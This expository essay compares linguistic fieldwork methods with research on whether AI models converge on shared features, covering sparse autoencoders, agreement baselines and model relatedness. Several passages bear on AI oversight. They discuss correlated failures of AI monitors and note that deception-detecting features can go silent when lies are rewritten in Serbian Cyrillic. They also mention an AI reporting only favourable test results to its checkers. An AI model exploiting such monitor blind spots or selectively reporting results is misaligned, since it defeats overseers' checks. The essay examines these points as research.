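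A researcher could use such a tree the way linguists use theirs, to check whether two models agree more than their relationship would predict. But controlling for the PhyloLM tree could remove the convergence the researcher is looking for, because the tree is built from what models write. If two unrelated models wrote alike because they had both learned the same truths about the world, the tree would show them as related. Linguists mostly avoid this problem because Jäger's tree of languages is built from the sounds of words, which are largely arbitrary, so two languages with many similar-sounding words probably inherited or borrowed them. Yax and colleagues reduced the problem for PhyloLM by avoiding prompts with only one sensible continuation. Developers' records of what they trained each model on would be better still.

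### Shared mistakes

Mistakes are useful for the same reason as the sounds of words. Models that answer a question correctly have an obvious reason to agree, but there are many ways to be wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of agreement based on this, called CAPA. It adapts the error consistency score from research on image recognition, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be. In CAPA, written $\kappa_p$, the observed agreement $c^{p}_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models pick the same answer to a multiple-choice question, averaged over all the questions:

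$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

where $D$ is the set of questions, $O(x)$ the answers offered for question $x$, and $p_1(o)$ the probability that the first model gives to answer $o$. The agreement to expect by chance depends on $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer:

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}.$$

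The second term assumes that an independent model spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong answers.

Suppose two models answer questions with four options, always with full confidence, and each is right 70% of the time. Chance agreement is $0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52$. Both are right on 65% of the questions and both are wrong on 25%, including 17% on which they choose the same wrong answer. They therefore agree on 82% of the questions, so $\kappa_p$ is $(0.82 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52)$, or about 0.63. Error consistency would be higher, at 0.76, because it also counts as agreement the 8% of questions on which they choose different wrong answers.

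Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models and two collections of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may have changed since. Its cause is unclear. Question difficulty seems to explain little of the trend, which was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. Using a different architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse.

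The trend toward shared mistakes is hard to explain if models agree because they represent the same world, since that is not an obvious reason to make the same mistakes. We would expect the trend if capable models increasingly share data and training methods. Flawed questions could also explain it, because where the answer key is wrong, good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together.

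Kuai and colleagues also looked for shared mistakes, in 18 models from six families, but they controlled for the difficulty of each question. If two models each fail 10% of questions at some level of difficulty, they should both fail on 1% of them by chance. If both fail on 5%, their failures are not independent. The researchers found statistically significant dependence of this kind, which is a problem for anyone who relies on several AI monitors not to fail together.

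### How much ten models count for

A standard formula shows how quickly dependence reduces the value of additional cases. Suppose that $n$ models each provide a measurement with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the measurements of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big).$$

An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent measurements would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*:

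$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.8, ten models count as about 1.2 independent cases, and no number of models can count as more than 1.25. The overseer who found the deception feature in five models had the equivalent of 1.19 independent cases, and a sixth model would raise that to 1.20.

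The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration. $\kappa_p$ can't replace it in the formula, because it measures whether models choose the same answers, and the overseer needs to know whether their features go wrong on the same cases. The formula also assumes that all pairs of models are equally related. Suppose ten models come from two families of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each family and 0.1 between families. They count as 2.1 independent cases. Ten models from ten different families, with the same 0.1 correlation between them, would count as 5.3. The overseer would learn much more by choosing distantly related models than by adding more from the same families, which is the idea behind balanced sampling.

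AI researchers, unlike linguists, can also create new cases. They could train one model only on chemistry papers and another only on novels, then see which features both learn. But people would still have written all of the text, so the comparison wouldn't show what a learner would find without human input.

### Natural concepts and inherited ones

English *mother* and Hindi *mātā* go back to the same word, so they are poor evidence that every society would come up with a word for mothers. Their shared ancestry does support the inference that a translator can use one for the other, because it is part of the reason this works.

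The same may be true of models. If five models learned about deception from the same human text, their agreement is weak evidence that deception is a natural concept that any intelligent learner would form. Someone predicting whether a very different kind of AI system would have the concept should give the five models hardly more weight than one. The overseer, however, only needs her feature to apply to the cases that people call deception, and if the models inherited the concept from people, she has a reason to expect that it will.

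Models can inherit a human category from text only as far as the text shows which cases belong to it. Many writers have described sellers who hide a fault from a buyer, so a model has plenty of examples of that kind of deception. There is also a lot of text about medical confidentiality, and very little of it treats confidentiality as deception. A model that confused the two would make worse predictions. But the text constrains the model as a whole, not each of its features, so one feature could respond to both cases while others distinguish them.

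The fund manager who misleads clients using only true statements is a harder case, because people disagree about whether to call this deception and often use other words for it. Few people have written about some other situations, such as an AI system that reports only its most favourable test results to the people checking it, so the text contains even less for models to learn from. The five models might still agree about such a case, but only because the text left them all with the same gap and they filled it the same way.

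## Does elicitation create the categories it finds?

Even languages with no common history would look alike if linguists questioned all their speakers from the same English word list. If a linguist asked for the words for *in*, *on* and *under*, and each speaker supplied something for each, every language would seem to distinguish being in a thing from being on it. The similarity would come from the elicitation, not the languages. The same could happen with AI models, since researchers apply much the same tools to all of them.

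### From word lists to pictures

In *A Guide to Stimulus-Based Elicitation for Semantic Categories*, Majid explains why many field linguists now prefer pictures and videos to word lists. Two words can be translations of each other without having the same meaning, and speakers may copy the wording of a question instead of using their most natural expression. Recorded stories avoid this, but the word a linguist wants to study may rarely occur in them. Asking whether a sentence is acceptable is also unreliable, because people who reject it at first may accept it after enough questions.

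With a picture, the linguist knows exactly what the speaker was describing and can show the same thing to speakers of any language. Suppose a language has a special plural for small numbers. A translation list would only give "a few". Majid suggests showing speakers pictures of different numbers of objects to find out whether the form covers two, whether it means exactly four, and at what number speakers switch to the ordinary plural.

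However, pictures can only reveal distinctions that the linguist has built into them. If all the pictures show people, the linguist won't discover from them that the language has a different plural for animals. Majid therefore advises anyone who compares languages to look up the distinctions that unrelated languages make and include them in the pictures.

Bohnemeyer (2011), in *A practical epistemology for semantic elicitation in the field and elsewhere*, divides elicitation into a stimulus, a task and a response, and a linguist can misjudge each of them. Westerners see one drawing as a horse in full gallop, but Arrernte children in central Australia thought it showed a dead horse lying in the dirt. Speakers may also interpret the task differently than the linguist intended. A speaker shown a drawing and asked "Where is the cup?" might reasonably answer "Right here, in the picture". The linguist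 can prevent this by asking the speaker to imagine someone looking for the cup who can't see it, but even slight changes to this story change the answers. Bohnemeyer's "Golden Rule" is that a response counts as evidence only once the linguist has established how the speaker understood the stimulus and the task, and what the speaker meant by the response.

The task can even change which cases a word seems to cover. Yucatec Maya speakers can use a verb that linguists gloss as "ascend" for a marble going up a plank. Listeners normally assume that the marble moved. But the verb can also describe a clip in which the plank moves and the marble ends up on top of it, as long as the speaker first explains that the plank moved. A linguist who only asks people to describe the clip might never hear the verb and so conclude that it doesn't apply, but would get a different result by asking whether the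 verb could be true of the clip.

John Lucy objects that the analyst groups the words together, and Majid replies by looking for independent evidence. In Arrernte, colour words belong to a larger grammatical class of words for the surfaces of things, which seems to support Lucy. But when speakers heard a colour word and said the first word that came to mind, they overwhelmingly chose another colour word. This task used no colour chart, so the chart can't have created the group.

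### Seventy-one drawings

The most widely used pictures for studying spatial language are the 71 drawings in the *Topological Relations Picture Series* (Bowerman and Pederson 1992). Melissa Bowerman originally designed the task for young children. Each drawing shows one object in relation to another, such as a cup on a table, a fish in a bowl, a ring on a finger or a spoon under a cloth.

Levinson and Meira (2003), in *‘Natural Concepts’ in the Spatial Topological Domain*, used the drawings to test the idea that the simplest spatial notions, such as containment, support and nearness, are universal, and that languages express them directly in small words like *in* and *on*. The idea goes back to the psychologist Jean Piaget. If it is right, these words should group the drawings in much the same way in every language.

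The researchers collected descriptions of the drawings in nine unrelated languages. They took the adposition from each answer (a word like *in* that comes before or after a noun) and grouped the drawings that shared one. In English, the drawings of the cup on the table and the fish in the bowl fall into different groups. Spanish speakers can use *en* for both, although they often choose more specific words. The researchers then treated two drawings as similar if many of the languages used the same word for both. This gave them a map of spatial meanings that didn't come from any single language.

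The languages differed too much for the strong version of the theory to be true. But each word tended to cover a compact region of the map, and words from different languages tended to cluster around certain areas. Levinson and Meira compared this with colour, where languages also seem to divide a common space in successive steps. *“Natural concepts” revisited in the spatial-topological domain* (Carstensen, Kachergis and colleagues, 2019) offers further support, finding substantial agreement among speakers of seven languages on the best examples of spatial relations.

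Pictures worked well as a method here. The drawings concentrate on relations like *in* and *on*, yet they produced evidence against the claim that every language has those two categories, which a translation list could hardly have done. The compact regions that words cover on the map are somewhat less impressive, because the map was built from the same answers that supplied the words.

The choice of drawings also limits the result. Carstensen, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *The space of spatial relations*, complained that the series covers only a small part of spatial meaning, and unsystematically. Li, Carstensen and colleagues (March 2026), in *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets*, measured this gap in coverage. They combined the 71 drawings with two other picture sets and 42 new scenes, for a total of 220, and obtained a label for every scene in 23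 languages. They defined the similarity of two scenes as the share of languages that give both the same label.

To measure how well a set of pictures covers the whole collection, they scored each of the 220 scenes by its similarity to the closest picture in the set, then averaged the scores. A set that covers everything scores 1.

The 71 drawings scored 0.914 for coverage, partly because the collection consists mainly of *in* and *on* scenes, which the drawings already covered well, and partly because the drawings cover themselves perfectly. Without them, the average for the other 149 scenes is about 0.87. Nine of the 42 new scenes, including a fish outside its bowl and New Zealand lying east of Australia, had no similarity to any of the 71 drawings. Adding all 42 raised coverage to 0.964, whereas adding the 63 pictures from an earlier set designed for *in* and *on* raised it only to 0.918.

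The labels came from a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which makes the exact scores less trustworthy. Li and colleagues told the model which objects each picture showed and, for nearly all the languages, which English spatial term went with it. When they removed the pictures and kept only the text, the model's labels matched human ones about as well as before, so the task was closer to translation than to describing pictures. In Korean, the model often chose a general marker of location where speakers had used verbs meaning "fitted on" or "hanging", so it missed distinctions that Korean speakers make.

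The main conclusion doesn't depend on the model, however. Li and colleagues also showed the 42 new scenes to people. For 15 of the scenes, the most common English description was one that English speakers in an earlier study had never used for the original drawings, and the same was true of 13 scenes in Chinese. Levinson and Meira's evidence that languages differ still holds, because more pictures could only reveal further differences. Their evidence about where word meanings cluster is less secure, because an area with many drawings is more likely to look like a cluster.

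### The same model, questioned again

A linear probe resembles a translation list, because the researcher supplies the concept and looks for a match in the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is more like a set of pictures. In Bohnemeyer's terms, the texts are the stimulus, the task is to rebuild the model's activations from a few active features, and the response is the dictionary of features.

The analogy is imperfect in a way that makes the problem worse for AI. The Yucatec verb for "ascend" existed before any linguist asked about it, but the features in the dictionary don't exist until a researcher trains the SAE. Researchers also can't ask the model how it understood the task. But they can repeat an interview with only one irrelevant detail changed, which linguists can't do because a speaker would remember the first interview.

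In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same small language model, Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order. They differed only in their seed, a number that determines the random values from which an SAE starts training.

The features in the two dictionaries are in no particular order, so they have to be matched before the dictionaries can be compared. Paulo and Belrose measured the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then looked for the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Pairing each feature in turn with the most similar one still available can miss this pairing. Suppose A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with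 B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and only 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0, whereas pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm, an established method, finds the best pairing even for very large dictionaries.

Each feature has one direction for reading the activations and another for rebuilding them. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. For larger SAEs on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even when they compared nine SAEs of Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

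Many of these unmatched features looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would be active, but its assigned partner in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. A researcher with only the first dictionary would have had no reason to doubt the feature, and one with only the second wouldn't have known it was missing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that its features shouldn't be read as a complete list of those the model uses.

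How well an SAE rebuilds a model's activations doesn't show whether its features would recur in another SAE. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, an SAE for Gemma-2-2B preserved most of the model's behaviour, but only 2% of its features had a close match in the 500-million-token SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

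### Which features come back

The features that fail to recur may just be noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues investigated this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), using 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 and differing only in their seed. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar one. About half of the features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About a tenth were unstable and recurred in at most 5%.

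Removing the stable features damaged the rebuilt activations much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic explanations of unstable features used the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Explanations of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader groups of meaning. This is reassuring for anyone who hopes to find concepts like deception, which are more like the features that recur.

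The proportion of stable features depends on the type of SAE, however. All the SAEs in this table had 16,384 features and used the same layer of GPT-2.

| Type of SAE | Average active features | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty for large entries | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
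| TopK | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 90.2% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 60.2% | 3.8% | 90.2% |

The model was the same throughout, so a finding that half of its features are reproducible partly reflects the SAE. The SAE type with the most stable features also reconstructed the activations least accurately, so it is hard to say which row is closest to the truth. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but that share levelled off at around 8%.

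Gerasimov and colleagues also found that although the unstable features rarely reappeared individually, together they occupied much the same region of the model's activations in every run, so they aren't simply noise. Different sets of directions can describe the same region, just as two people can locate any point on a map when one measures distances north and east and the other measures north-east and north-west. To test whether this could produce unstable features, the researchers made artificial data with 80 features in unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 nearly every time, while features from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

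Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model can divide its representations differently, much as Levinson and Meira found that languages divide a common space of spatial meanings differently. But Levinson and Meira compared different languages, while here the differences arise within a single model. So if an SAE finds a feature in one model and no counterpart is found in another, the two models may still contain the same information, since a second SAE on the first model might have missed the feature too.

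The evidence is less helpful in the other direction. A feature that recurs in all 96 runs can't be an accident of the seed, but every run used the same texts and task. Showing Hanunóo speakers the same dry colour chips 96 times would also have produced very stable answers. Gerasimov and colleagues did find far fewer stable features in a network with random weights, so stability depends on something the model has learned, but it doesn't establish that the model itself uses the category.

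### One dictionary for four models

Comparing different models adds another difficulty to the one about seeds. The usual approach is *post-hoc matching*, which pairs the features of separately trained SAEs. Ognev and colleagues did this for four models from different developers, Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with roughly one to two billion parameters. The typical correlation between a feature and its best match in another model was about 0.43. Some of the disagreement between models probably comes from the SAEs, because matching two SAEs with different seeds on the same model gave a correlation of only 0.77.

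The shared dictionary SharedSAE raised the correlations between models by a factor of 1.8 while retaining 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explained. The way features are selected matters for interpreting this increase. For each piece of text, each model's encoder scores all 32,768 features. Training rescales the scores so that no model dominates, adds them across the four models, and makes the 128 features with the highest totals active in every model.

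Here is a small example with two models and two features, of which only one may be active.

| | Feature "court" | Feature "contract" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model's scores | 0.8 | 0.6 | "Court" |
| Second model's scores | 0 | 1 | "Contract" |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.6 | "Contract" for both |

Without the joint rule, the models would disagree. The rule makes "contract" active in both and "court" inactive in both, so they appear to agree perfectly. The correlation rises because it also counts the shared zeros. The rule would produce this agreement even if the models had little in common.

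Letting each model choose its own 128 features is therefore a better test. The typical correlation for SharedSAE then fell from 0.90 to 0.79, and the factor of 1.8 is based on the lower figure. On average, the four models chose 59 of their 128 features in common, compared with about 3 expected by chance. An earlier method, SPARC, had a typical correlation of 0.94 under the joint rule and zero when each model chose alone. Judged only by the joint figure, SPARC would have looked like the better shared dictionary. The zero exaggerates the disagreement, though, because it mostly reflects features that are rarely active, and SPARC's four models still chose 49 features in common.

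Competition for the 128 places can also hide agreement, just as a speaker describing a clip may not use a word that would be true of it. Ognev and colleagues examined 66 features that seemed to belong to only one model. When they ignored the competition and looked at the encoders' raw scores, 41 of the features also responded in other models. Only 24, less than 0.1% of the dictionary, responded in a single model.

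That number is strikingly low, but training would push it down anyway, because a feature that only one model can use does little to help rebuild the other models' activations. When each model chooses alone, the joint rule no longer forces agreement during measurement, but the encoders still reflect what they learned in training. In an earlier version, removing the pressure to rebuild from other models' features reduced the typical correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Training therefore produced some of the agreement, although most of it remained after this change.

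In a stronger test, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and added a model that had not been used to create it, training only the new model's encoder and decoder. When they left out each of the four models in turn and added it afterwards, its features correlated with the others' as strongly as if it had been included from the start. The same procedure worked for Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from another developer, and for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture.

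The new model clearly contains the information that the shared features need. But training its encoder is rather like teaching English to a Yucatec speaker. She might learn to use *enter* exactly as English speakers do and refuse to apply it to the bee under the toy house. That would show that she can perceive the difference between the two bees, but not that she grouped events in the English way before the lessons, and we know that her own language doesn't. Similarly, a dictionary trained to be shared can't establish by itself that the models already had the same concepts.

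Evidence from outside the dictionary can help, such as amplifying a feature and seeing which words each model becomes more likely to produce. When two models shared a feature, the 30 words it promoted most strongly in each typically overlapped by 19%, compared with zero for mismatched features. This is an underestimate because the models' tokenizers and languages differ. One feature, for example, promoted words about sedimentary rock in English in one model and in Chinese in another. Ognev and colleagues describe the functional agreement as partial, which seems right. It is a more convincing sign of common concepts than the correlations, because the training never rewarded it directly.

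### The same sentence in two scripts

Naming a feature from example texts is another elicitation step, and it often works poorly even when the features are shared. In one test of SharedSAE, only about one in ten label-model pairs met the researchers' standard for clarity, and separate SAEs did no better.

A clear label can also be wrong about cases that the labelling never included. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A simple rule converts one to the other without losing information, so a sentence can look very different while its language, wording and meaning stay the same.

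Karne used 300 sentences from news, travel and educational texts, and an SAE for each layer of Gemma-3-27B. Karne tested only features that were active for both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it, and whose public label described a topic or meaning. If the label is accurate, such a feature should also be active for the Serbian version. The table gives the share of cases where the feature was inactive.

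| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to respond to Serbian about four times as often as to reworded English. This comparison is slightly biased against Serbian, because Karne had selected features that responded to the original English sentences. Comparing Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic script avoids this bias, since neither was used in the selection. The features failed about equally often on the two scripts at layer 16, but at layer 53 they failed on Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on Latin. One feature labelled "political leaders" responded to a sentence about the Chinese leader Hu in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not to the same Serbian sentence in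 Cyrillic.

The model may still have understood the sentence when the feature was missing. A related feature may have been active instead, and Karne looked only at the end of each sentence. But the label didn't indicate that the feature depended on the script. Karne suggests that labels describe how features behave in the languages and scripts that were most common in training, and Serbian Cyrillic is rare on the web. The labelling has the same limitation that Conklin's dry colour chips would have had. If the example texts are nearly all in widely used languages, whoever names the feature can't discover from them that the script matters.

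Agreement between models wouldn't reveal the problem either. The overseer's five deception features could rise and fall together on millions of English passages, yet all stay inactive when somebody writes the same lies in Serbian Cyrillic. Testing more English passages would only make her more confident. She could check by converting a few hundred deceptive Serbian messages from one script to the other, which would take a computer less than a second, and seeing whether the features still activate.

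## How much agreement arises by chance or coarse measurement?

Any two ways of sorting the same things will agree to some extent by chance. An agreement score therefore means little without a *null baseline*, the score we would expect if the two were unrelated. Researchers can easily choose a baseline that almost anything would beat, and linguistic research on colour provides a good example of how to avoid this.

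### Shuffling and rotating colours

In 2007 Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal asked whether languages divide up colours in a particularly good way. They called a colour vocabulary well formed if colours with the same name look similar and colours with different names look different. Every real language will score fairly well, since people generally give neighbouring colours the same name.

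The obvious baseline, shuffling the names among the colours, would show only that people name neighbouring colours alike, which nobody doubted. Suppose a language divides a ring of 40 hues between two words, each covering 20 neighbouring hues. There are about 69 billion ways to divide 40 hues equally between two words, and only 20 of them keep each word's hues together. The language would therefore beat practically every shuffle, wherever its boundaries were.

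Regier, Kay and Khetarpal instead rotated each vocabulary around the hue circle, which in the example compares the language with just the 20 orderly divisions. The real vocabularies generally scored higher than their rotated versions. Rotation changes only where the words lie, and this affects the score because the space of colours as people see them is irregular. On a perfectly regular colour circle, every rotation would score the same. Kay and Regier had earlier used rotation to test whether languages agree with one another, but here it was used to test whether each language's categories are well placed, regardless of other languages.

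Xu and colleagues took a similar precaution. They rotated the vocabularies from their laboratory chains because their measure of mismatch with real languages falls automatically once people start giving neighbouring colours the same label.

A result can beat a strict baseline and still leave a lot unexplained. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, point out that the 2007 study considered only systems of up to six categories. When they applied its criterion to larger systems, the results were mixed for seven to ten categories and unsatisfactory for eleven, the number in most industrialized societies. They suggest that further criteria matter as colour vocabularies grow.

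### What unrelated models score

Two unrelated AI models don't score zero on the usual measures of similarity. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the clearest case. With only two inputs, linear CKA is always 1, whatever the models are like, because after subtracting the average there is nothing left to compare but a single line between two points. More inputs make accidental agreement less likely. More dimensions make it more likely again, since a wide model has more directions that might happen to line up with those of another model. Shi and colleagues give the average score when the inputs of one model are in random order:

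$$\text{chance CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{P_X P_Y}}{n-1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, and $P_X$ and $P_Y$ are the effective numbers of dimensions over which each model's activations spread. For a table of random numbers with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, $P$ is about $nd/(n+d)$, so the chance score is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, two such tables score about 0.5. With eight times as many dimensions as inputs, they score about 0.89. The activations of real models are less spread out than random numbers, so their chance score is lower, but Gröger and colleagues found that it also rises with width.

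Mutual nearest neighbours is much less vulnerable to this. Suppose a vision model gives a picture ten nearest neighbours among 1,023 others, and a language model chooses ten for the picture's caption without any relation to the first ten. Each of the language model's choices has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being a match, so the two sets have about 0.098 items in common on average. The score divides this by ten:

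$$\frac{k}{n-1} = \frac{10}{1023} \approx 0.0098.$$

The formula doesn't include the models' width. The 0.16 agreement that Huh and colleagues reported between vision and language models was therefore about 16 times the chance level for a single pair of layers.

The choice of layers also inflates scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model should correspond to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with two layers each have 4 pairs, while two models with 32 layers each have 1,024. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 4 would average one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 1,024 would average 3.2 above it. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Large models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both problems make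 them look more alike than small ones, which is the trend the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems with a procedure that works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and note the highest.
2. Pair each picture with a random caption, using the same random order for all layers of the language model.
3. Compute all the scores again and note the highest.
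4. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the results exceed.
5. Rescale the original score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.50, a CKA of 0.60 is corrected to 0.20. The best pair of layers should be chosen again after each shuffle, because some of the inflation remained when Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair separately and then chose the best. Kay and Regier had already taken the equivalent precaution with colour words by finding each word's nearest counterpart again in every rotated version.

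Gröger and colleagues then re-examined 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between items or on one overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

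This baseline is closer to shuffling colour names than to rotating them. It leaves each model's own arrangement intact, as rotation does for a language. But giving every picture a random caption destroys even the crudest relation between the models, so a very general resemblance, such as placing animals apart from buildings, is enough to beat it. A stricter test would shuffle captions only within a kind, so that a picture of a dog always received a caption about a dog. If the score hardly fell, the models would agree about little more than kinds of things.

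### More pictures, fewer shared neighbours

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, addressed the same question by changing the measurement's *grain*, or how fine a distinction it can detect. Suppose a collection of 1,024 pictures contains only two cars. A vision model and a language model will both pick one car as the nearest neighbour of the other, because there are no other cars to choose from. In a collection of millions, the vision model might choose a car photographed in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make of car, so their choices would no longer match, even though both are sensible.

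The researchers looked for neighbours of the same 1,024 pictures and captions in larger collections, using DINOv2 as the vision model and OpenLLaMA as the language model.

| Collection | Chance level, ten neighbours | Agreement, ten neighbours | Agreement, one neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items from Wikipedia | 0.0098 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million items from the web | 0.0000007 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

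By these figures, agreement on ten neighbours in the larger collection is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so it is clearly not all chance. (Koepke and colleagues put it at about 800 times, which doesn't seem to fit their own scores.) But when the chance level is nearly zero, even slight agreement can exceed it by a huge factor. A score of 0.008 means that the two sets of ten neighbours share only 0.08 items on average. In the examples the researchers inspected, most of the surviving matches were near-duplicates they had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

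When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1% of all items, agreement stayed stable. They base their dispute with Gröger and colleagues on this result. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they argue that the "local" agreement that survived the correction was itself coarse. The two models place cars with cars, and the test couldn't detect whether they agreed on anything finer.

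Koepke and colleagues seem to be right about how detailed the agreement is. Gröger and colleagues established that the agreement on neighbours isn't due to chance, but that doesn't settle its level of detail. English *enter* and Yucatec *óok* also agree far beyond chance on ordinary cases, but differ on unusual ones.

It is harder to judge how badly models disagree about details. For comparison, Koepke and colleagues report that agreement in pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collections grew. The fall therefore isn't an inevitable result of using more pictures. But two language models receive the same words and two vision models the same pixels, so some of their agreement may come from the input rather than from anything they learned. One pair was also made up of a smaller and a larger OpenLLaMA, which are closely related.

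Short captions could also lower the measured agreement. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, with generated captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions raised agreement, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Vision and language models then reached only 51–58% of the agreement found between vision models on representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the order of all the distances between images. They reached 83–92% on CKA, which gives the most weight to the broadest differences between images.

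One result fits the distinction between coarse and fine structure less well. For the order of distances within a class, agreement between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the level between vision models. For class averages, it was 0.79, which is at most 84% of the level between vision models, since the pair that agreed least scored 0.94. If vision and language models shared only coarse structure, the percentage within classes should be much lower than the percentage between them. They seem to share some of the finer order too, even though their closest neighbours rarely match.

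The way images and captions are paired can also lower the score without any change in the models. When Koepke and colleagues added several generated images for each caption, an image's nearest neighbour was often another image for the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour had to be a different caption. Agreement fell even after they adjusted the score to accept any image or caption from the right group. They treat this as a flaw in the measure rather than evidence that the models differ.

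The researchers also tested whether better language models still agree more with vision models. This trend held in the collection of 1,024 items but disappeared with ten neighbours and a million items. Among 55 language models, recent ones did not continue the original trend when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though they partly continued it on two older benchmarks that are closer to predicting text. DINOv2 was the only family of vision models in this comparison, so better vision models might have changed the result.

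### Two attempts to reconcile the results

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 try to explain how careful researchers reached such different conclusions from much the same models.

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores exact distances, so they compared the models' *minimum spanning trees*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the shortest total length and no loops. Two models score high if their trees contain the same links, however long the links are.

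All 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than chance would explain, and more capable models generally shared more. You and colleagues then required the lengths to match as well, by giving each shared link a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log(\text{length in first model}/\text{length in second})|}{t}\right),$$

where a smaller $t$ is stricter and the lengths are relative to the typical size of distances in each model. A link that is 10% longer in one model keeps 91% of its weight at $t = 1$, 39% at $t = 0.1$ and almost nothing at $t = 0.01$. Agreement between trees fell to 83%, 35% and 5.5% of its original level at these settings, and agreement on neighbours fell almost as fast. The rise with capability also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

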